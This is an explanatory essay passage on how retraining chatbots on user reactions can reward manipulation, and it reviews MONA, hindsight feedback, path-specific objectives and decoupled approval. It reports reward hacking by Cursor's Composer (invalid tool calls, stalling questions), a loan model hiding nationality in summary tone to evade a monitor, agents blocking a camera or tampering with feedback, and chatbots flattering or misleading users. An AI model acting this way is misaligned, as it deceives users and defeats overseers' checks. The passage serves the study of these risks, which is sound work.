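Within each version, frank replies score five points higher. In the pooled data, flattering replies score 7.8 points higher, because most of them went to users whom the same version had already put in a good mood. A reward model that can't infer a user's mood from the conversation would learn to score flattery higher. Although its horizon is one, the ratings it learns from include the effects of earlier sessions, much as in the Q-learning test. Comparing two replies to the same user at the same moment avoids this error.

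### Choosing a version by what users do later

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to different groups of users and compares the results. If each user keeps the same version for weeks, the test measures R(θ, θ), including the gain from steering. With the same scores, a version that is always frank averages 5, while one that always flatters averages 20 after the first session. Single-turn training would make either version franker, but a company choosing by the higher average would release the flattering one.

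Choosing model versions by return visits or conversation length also systematically favors models that influence users. This selection pressure is weaker than a gradient's because each test compares only a few versions. If the versions' effects on return visits are normally distributed and the test measures them accurately, the best of five will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. The gains can add up if each winner is used to develop the next set of versions.

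Companies look at usage and retention when they test chatbots. OpenAI says it examines usage patterns, among other results, in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said users were more likely to return daily to the GPT-4o version that stood out in testing before the April 2025 update. Chai judged its rules for choosing replies by how many users were still active on day 30. These examples don't show how much selection added to the effect of training models on users' reactions.

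Assigning users to a random version at every session would be a form of context swapping. With two versions, half of each version's users would arrive in a flattered mood. The frank version would average 15 and the flattering one 10, so the frank version would win the test. But effects within a session would remain, and a company couldn't tell which version had brought a user back.

### Memory and judges that look ahead

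If an app stores notes between conversations, a reply can change the prompt of the next session. For example, a model that agrees with a user that her sister never valued her may save that as a note, and later replies will build on it. As long as training treats the new prompt as fixed, the note changes only the data. But if the developer also credits the first reply with ratings from later sessions, or uses those ratings to choose between model versions, the process can favour models that leave notes which raise later ratings. OpenAI observed that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but this describes the model's behaviour in use and doesn't show that training rewarded the model for what it stored.

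Later effects can also enter through the score. An annotator may prefer a clarifying question because it should lead to a better answer, or a warm reply because it should keep the user talking. If a reward model has learned to predict ratings at the end of a conversation, its score for a reply includes the reply's expected effect on the user. Jiang and colleagues' method for improving whole conversations with a single-turn optimiser relies on this kind of prediction. The pressure is therefore as systematic as in multi-turn training, though it covers only the effects that the annotator or reward model predicts. Whether it encourages manipulation depends on what is being predicted. Any influence that raises the user's next rating is rewarded if the score predicts that rating, but not if it predicts whether the advice will turn out to be correct.

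### Retraining on live users at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published two accounts of frequent retraining on users' reactions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

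$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25 per cent. Releasing an updated model and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Jain doesn't report any gaming.

The published gradient is single-turn and is computed with the state of the user's code drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. In practice, an accepted suggestion changes the code that the next suggestion starts from, but the formula includes no credit for this effect on the model's later inputs.

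Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks. In the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users' dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code.

Cursor also describes two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. Agents use tool calls to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making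 fewer edits and changed the reward.

Neither trick involved manipulating users or needed credit for later turns. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that each attempt becomes something like a bug report. That is plausible for broken code, which programmers notice and complain about, but less so for flattery, which gives users no reason to complain.

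Cursor also tests each new version before releasing it, so it has an outer loop that can run several times a day. Running the outer loop at short intervals made failures more likely in Krueger and colleagues' tests, but Cursor describes checking one new version for serious regressions rather than copying the best of a large population. The company expects future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, and the user's feedback to cover a complete outcome. A single turn could then include effects that now take many turns to appear.

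### What a developer has to hold fixed

For a single-turn objective to give no credit for later effects, the developer has to meet several conditions outside the loss:

- Training compares replies to the same prompt, from the same user in the same state, or uses prompts that no version of the model has influenced.
- The judge scores a reply before it has further consequences and doesn't try to predict them.
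- Ratings from a later session never count towards the reply that shaped the app's memory of the user.
- The developer chooses between versions, reward weights and training settings by scores for single replies to a shared set of prompts, and not by return visits or by ratings from people who have used one version for weeks.

These conditions remove the credit for later effects, but they don't stop the data from changing. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the prompts and the judges' tastes fixed from one round to the next, which is impossible for a service that retrains on its own users. A model that meets every condition may still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues point out that a model with no incentive to change someone's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

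## Methods that combine foresight with protection against manipulation

Training that ignores every later effect of a reply gives a clarifying question no credit for leading to better advice. Four methods try to reward foresight without rewarding manipulation. MONA rewards a reply based on an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. With hindsight feedback, the judge rates a reply after seeing its consequences. Path-specific objectives count later rewards, except those a reply gained by changing the user. In decoupled approval, people judge a different reply from the one the model gave.

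### MONA: an overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a horizon of one step with a reward that looks further ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a chat, a step would usually be one reply, and its reward is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(x,y)=r^I(x,y)+r^A(x,y)$$

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, such as the user's rating, and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's forecast of how much the reply will help later. The overseer can be a person, a trained reward model or a research team, and may ask the model being trained to explain its reply. But the overseer must score the reply without seeing its consequences.

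In the café example, two-turn training couldn't tell a useful question from flattery, but an overseer can do so by reading them. (The forecasts below are invented, like the ratings.)

| Reply | His rating now | His next rating | Two-turn return | Overseer's forecast | MONA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the rent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Guesses the rent | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
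| Flatters the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Criticises the plan | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

MONA rewards asking the user a clarifying question more than guessing what they want, because the overseer expects the question to lead to better advice. It also rewards criticism more than flattery, because the overseer expects little good to come of flattery.

### What MONA prevented in experiments

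Two of the experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on two-step tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same reward for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with the second step's reward.

In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. A language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.

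In a loan task, the model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

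The ordinarily trained model beat this score by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries. For two applicants with identical finances, it noted the Welsh applicant's very low debt-to-income ratio but cautioned about the English applicant's very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance. The monitor's penalty seems to have mattered little, since accidentally reversing its sign in one experiment left the results broadly the same. The loan task is therefore better evidence that the short horizon helps than that the overseer's forecast does.

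The forecast mattered more in a simple grid game in which the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent can double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. With an accurate forecast and a horizon of one step, the agent solved the task as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Without a forecast, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

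Farquhar and colleagues calculated the forecast from a policy that already solved the task properly, then added random errors. Larger errors made the agent less reliable, though even an inaccurate forecast could work with a well-chosen horizon. A real overseer may make systematic errors, such as overrating confident replies, which a model can learn to exploit.

### Why the overseer must not see the reaction

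A developer might want to improve the forecasts by basing them on what users did next. In a chat, this would undo the protection. Suppose the approval for a first reply is the average rating that users give on the following turn, E[r<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>]. In the notation used earlier for a conversation's gradient, the update for that reply becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_1(r_1+r^A)\big]=\mathbb{E}[g_1r_1]+\mathbb{E}[g_1r_2]$$

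Single-turn training leaves out the term g<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>. With that term included, flattering the café owner would again earn 1.5, and training would favour it over criticism. If a human overseer reads the owner's delighted answer before scoring the flattery, some of the same credit enters the score.

Farquhar and colleagues found this problem in the loan task. In one version, they based the approval for each summary on the decision that a frozen model made after reading it. The model in training got no credit for its own later decision, so training did not reward it for coordinating with itself. It still learned to slant its summaries, because the slant swayed the frozen model. A user whose reactions determine the approval could be swayed in the same way.

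An overseer who relies on forecasts can still reward bad behavior if the forecasts predict the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market about a loan summary. Traders who notice the nationality coded in the summary would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. Similarly, an overseer who forecasts a user's ratings instead of the benefit to the user would reward flattery.

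### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

With MONA, training rewards a long-term strategy only if the overseer can see why it is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably have given it a low rating. A tutoring model might likewise find an odd but very effective way of explaining fractions that no overseer would approve.

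If the forecast equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, MONA earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning typically earns more, including through tricks. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA, because they thought the risks it guards against were still limited.

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA also can't solve sycophancy in individual responses, and that the model still has an incentive to make the overseer think a reply will turn out well. In the therapy conversations that Williams and colleagues used, a user's immediate approval would still reinforce replies that encourage drug use unless the overseer's score outweighed that approval.

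Later work has repeated these warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that most methods that limit optimisation have not been tested in frontier systems, and describes MONA as a notable exception. But it warns that a highly powerful agent could still exploit approval. MONA's own tests with language models had only two steps per task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to the grid game and considers approval that a program has to learn, which any large chat service would also need. It stresses that neither half of MONA is enough alone. A short horizon still allows tricks that earn immediate reward, and an agent that plans many steps ahead can learn to influence the approval.

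### Hindsight feedback: judging after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and shows the judge the consequences before asking for a rating. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that guess. For example, a customer who believes a false claim about a television will be pleased with the conversation until the television arrives and they discover the claim was false.

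In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and then makes a decision. A language model acting as a world model predicts what happens next. The judge then compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about a product, so exaggeration can't improve it.

In the main experiments, a chatbot helped customers choose between three products. It had access to all the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. A purchase that did not meet the requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. A suitable purchase had a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

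Liang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using both DPO and PPO, a common policy-gradient method. A much larger Llama model simulated the customer and the world, and also served as the judge. In the hindsight version, the customer found out only whether the purchased product met the requirement.

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
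| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot left customers almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. The simulation helped even without being especially accurate. PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the world model.

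Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people, who chose products in a pretend shop. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. They could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
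| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so a thumbs-up button at the end of the chat would not have detected the difference. This is good evidence that later ratings can reveal harm that immediate ratings miss, although the setting was simple because each purchase clearly either met the requirement or didn't.

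### When hindsight fails

Even with hindsight, a judge can evaluate only what they get to see. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The chatbot trained with hindsight named a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher and found that it had the racks. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer could not tell from the outcome that they had overspent. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the judge full information about the options, which a real customer would rarely have.

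A harder problem arises when the reply changes the user's standards. Liang and colleagues' theory assumes that preferences stay fixed. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the part left out can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r<sub>max</sub> and r<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. As N grows, this limit shrinks towards zero, so waiting longer makes the judgement more accurate. But no amount of waiting helps with Bob, because once the system has converted him he approves of the conspiracy theories in hindsight too.

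In the Claude conversations, some users regretted sending messages Claude had written for them, and hindsight feedback could use that regret as a training signal. But it would also reinforce many of the replies that led users to false beliefs, since most of those users showed no regret.

A judge who hasn't talked to the chatbot could look at the same consequences and object. However, Farquhar and colleagues argue against hindsight feedback in general, because a model that gets credit for outcomes can learn to arrange outcomes that look good. They prefer forecasts, combined with other methods for catching individual bad replies. Which approach is safer depends on whether the model can more easily corrupt the forecast or the outcome. A false claim about a television corrupts the customer's forecast but can't change the television. But if the model can talk a user into reporting that everything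 went well, the reported outcome is no more trustworthy than the forecast.

### Path-specific objectives: leaving out credit for changing the user

A reply can raise later ratings in several ways, such as by drawing out useful information or improving the user's mood. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes counting only the acceptable ways. It divides the world into a robust part, which the system may use to earn reward, and a delicate part, such as political beliefs, which is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. The developer draws a causal diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it affects, then calculates the reward as if the arrows leading to the delicate part were missing.

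In a chat, the delicate part could be the user's cognitive state c. For two turns, the objective would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{c_1}(x_1,y_1)+R_{\bar c_2}(x_2,y_2)\big]$$

where x<sub>2</sub> is the conversation that follows the model's actual reply, and c̄<sub>2</sub> is the state the user would have been in after some default reply. This state is the same whatever the model writes, so the model earns nothing by changing it.

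The café owner rates the turn after flattery 0.9 because he is in a good mood. If he would rate it 0.5 in his usual mood, and that rating is used instead, flattery earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, less than the 1.3 for criticism. The question about rent still earns 1.5, because its later reward comes from the figures he supplies. In principle, using the usual-mood rating keeps the foresight and removes flattery's advantage over criticism without anybody judging the replies in advance.

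Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea in Krueger and colleagues' news-site simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust. When the outer loop selected recommenders, it scored them as if they had not changed readers' interests. Across 100 runs, interests drifted less than with ordinary selection, and accuracy stayed about the same. Swapping recommenders between environments slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

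### What the causal model needs

The rating of 0.5 in the café example comes from a hypothetical man who has heard the flattery but is in the mood of someone who hasn't, so no A/B test can supply it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions. They suggest approximations, such as simulating a trusted default policy or holding the user's state at its starting value. Both require a way to observe or model the user's state of mind.

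The developer also has to decide what counts as delicate, which is difficult in a chat because useful advice works by changing beliefs. If all beliefs are delicate, the model gets no credit for the money saved by a warning about the rent. Treating beliefs about the rent as robust restores that credit, but the model can then also earn credit by lying about the rent.

Carroll and colleagues found it difficult to define inaction for a chatbot, and choosing a default reply raises the same difficulty. An objective that ignores Bob's approval after his conversion also ignores Diana's later gratitude. Diana is the tired user with an AI personal trainer, and under this objective the trainer never nudges her.

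Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent the harmful side effects that worry Carroll and colleagues. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt have to assume what they call stability, meaning that the delicate part is unlikely to be harmed unless the system has a reason to change it. This assumption failed in their own simulation, where even random recommendations shifted readers' interests.

The method also lets a system exploit a change it had no incentive to cause. In a toy example, an agent won't push someone into a river to clear a shortcut, but it takes the shortcut if the person is already in the water. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the path-specific objective counts his immediate approval of the next theory but not its effect on his future state. The system therefore keeps showing him theories, as a myopic system does.

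### Decoupled approval: feedback on a different reply

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can interfere with their own feedback, such as an assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy. As in MONA, the feedback is approval that takes long-term consequences into account, and the horizon is one step. But the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and gets feedback on the other, called the query.

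Let δ(x, k) be the user's true approval of query k, and suppose that the action the agent carried out raises the feedback by b, whatever the query is. The update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(x,k)+b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,k)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big]$$

The extra amount b doesn't depend on the query, so it drops out, as earlier rewards did in the conversation gradient.

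Carroll and colleagues' flattered user fits this assumption exactly. In his ordinary mood he rates frankness 5 and flattery 0, and a good mood adds 20 points to both. With decoupled approval, he would read one reply and then judge another, perhaps from a short description. If the model flatters him with probability p, the frank replies he judges average 5 + 20p and the flattering ones average 20p. Frank replies score five points higher for every value of p, so the model gains nothing by putting him in a good mood.

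Bob doesn't fit the assumption, because converting him raises his score for conspiracy theories and lowers his score for everything else. Suppose he arrives in his natural state and the model shows him a theory with probability p before he judges the query. Theories then score −100 + 200p on average, and doing nothing scores 10 − 110p. Theories score higher if p is above about 35 per cent, so decoupled approval would discourage them while they are rare but reinforce them once they are common.

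Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game in which agents collect apples. The game stores the feedback in the positions of movable blocks, so an agent can change its score by pushing the blocks. The table shows the policy-gradient versions, along with standard reinforcement learning and an agent that received the true rewards directly.

| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true return |
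|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78 | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| True rewards, safe from tampering | 6 | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in tampering came with the switch to approval and a one-step horizon. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had nothing to gain from it and moved the blocks only by accident. For most agents, these results are averages of two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, and a human judge would know less about which actions lead to high reward.

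Decoupling is harder to apply to a chat than to the game. In the game, an agent can ask about pushing a block without pushing it, but a user usually has to read a reply to judge it, and reading it may be enough to flatter or mislead them. Showing the user a short description of the reply instead avoids some of this influence but leaves out much of what makes a reply good. An independent annotator could judge the full text, but a persuasive falsehood might mislead the annotator too. Decoupling also doesn't address a user's existing preferences, because someone who wants flattery will approve of it whatever their mood.

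### One user and four methods

A man who drinks a bottle of wine every evening asks the model to tell him that this is fine. One reply reassures him. Another mentions the risks and asks what the wine helps him with. An isolating reply tells him that friends who worry about his drinking don't understand him as well as the chatbot does. He rates these replies 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 immediately, and gives the next turn 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0, because the isolating reply makes him more dependent on the chatbot. With these and other invented scores, the replies would earn:

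| Training signal | Reassuring | Questioning | Isolating | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His ratings over two turns | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | Both ratings |
| MONA | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | His first rating and an overseer's forecast |
| Hindsight, if he regrets drinking | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | The consequences and his later verdict |
| Hindsight, if he doesn't | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | The same |
| Path-specific objective | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | A causal model of his state of mind |
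| Decoupled approval, with him as judge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | His view of replies that haven't yet affected him |

Under MONA, the overseer forecasts usefulness at 0.1 for reassurance, 0.8 for the question and 0 for the isolating reply. The question wins because the overseer recognises the harm and the forecast outweighs the man's rating. If the forecast counted only a quarter as much, reassurance would win by 0.825 to 0.7.

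Hindsight feedback depends on both what happens to the user and how he sees it. Suppose a user follows a chatbot's advice and it harms his liver. A simulation that ends the next morning may show nothing wrong. If it runs long enough to include a bad liver test, he may regret following the advice, unless the chatbot has convinced him that his doctor is exaggerating.

The path-specific objective removes the isolating reply's advantage by scoring the next turn 0.6 in every case, as if the user had received a neutral reply. Decoupled approval has a similar effect, because he judges each reply before it has made him dependent. But both methods still favour reassurance. They protect a user from being changed in ways that would increase the model's reward, and this user already wanted reassurance when he arrived.

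In this example, the question scores highest only when the score comes from an overseer or from the man's own regret. An overseer can do more than the filters Williams and colleagues tried, which removed harmful replies but left the rest to be ranked by users' ratings. However, if the overseer is a language model that misses subtle harm, as their filter did, training can exploit what it misses. An overseer may also overrule a man who knows the risks and has decided to accept them. A developer could look for better overseers by checking which ones lead to the most satisfied users a month later, but users' reactions would then influence training again through the choice of overseer.
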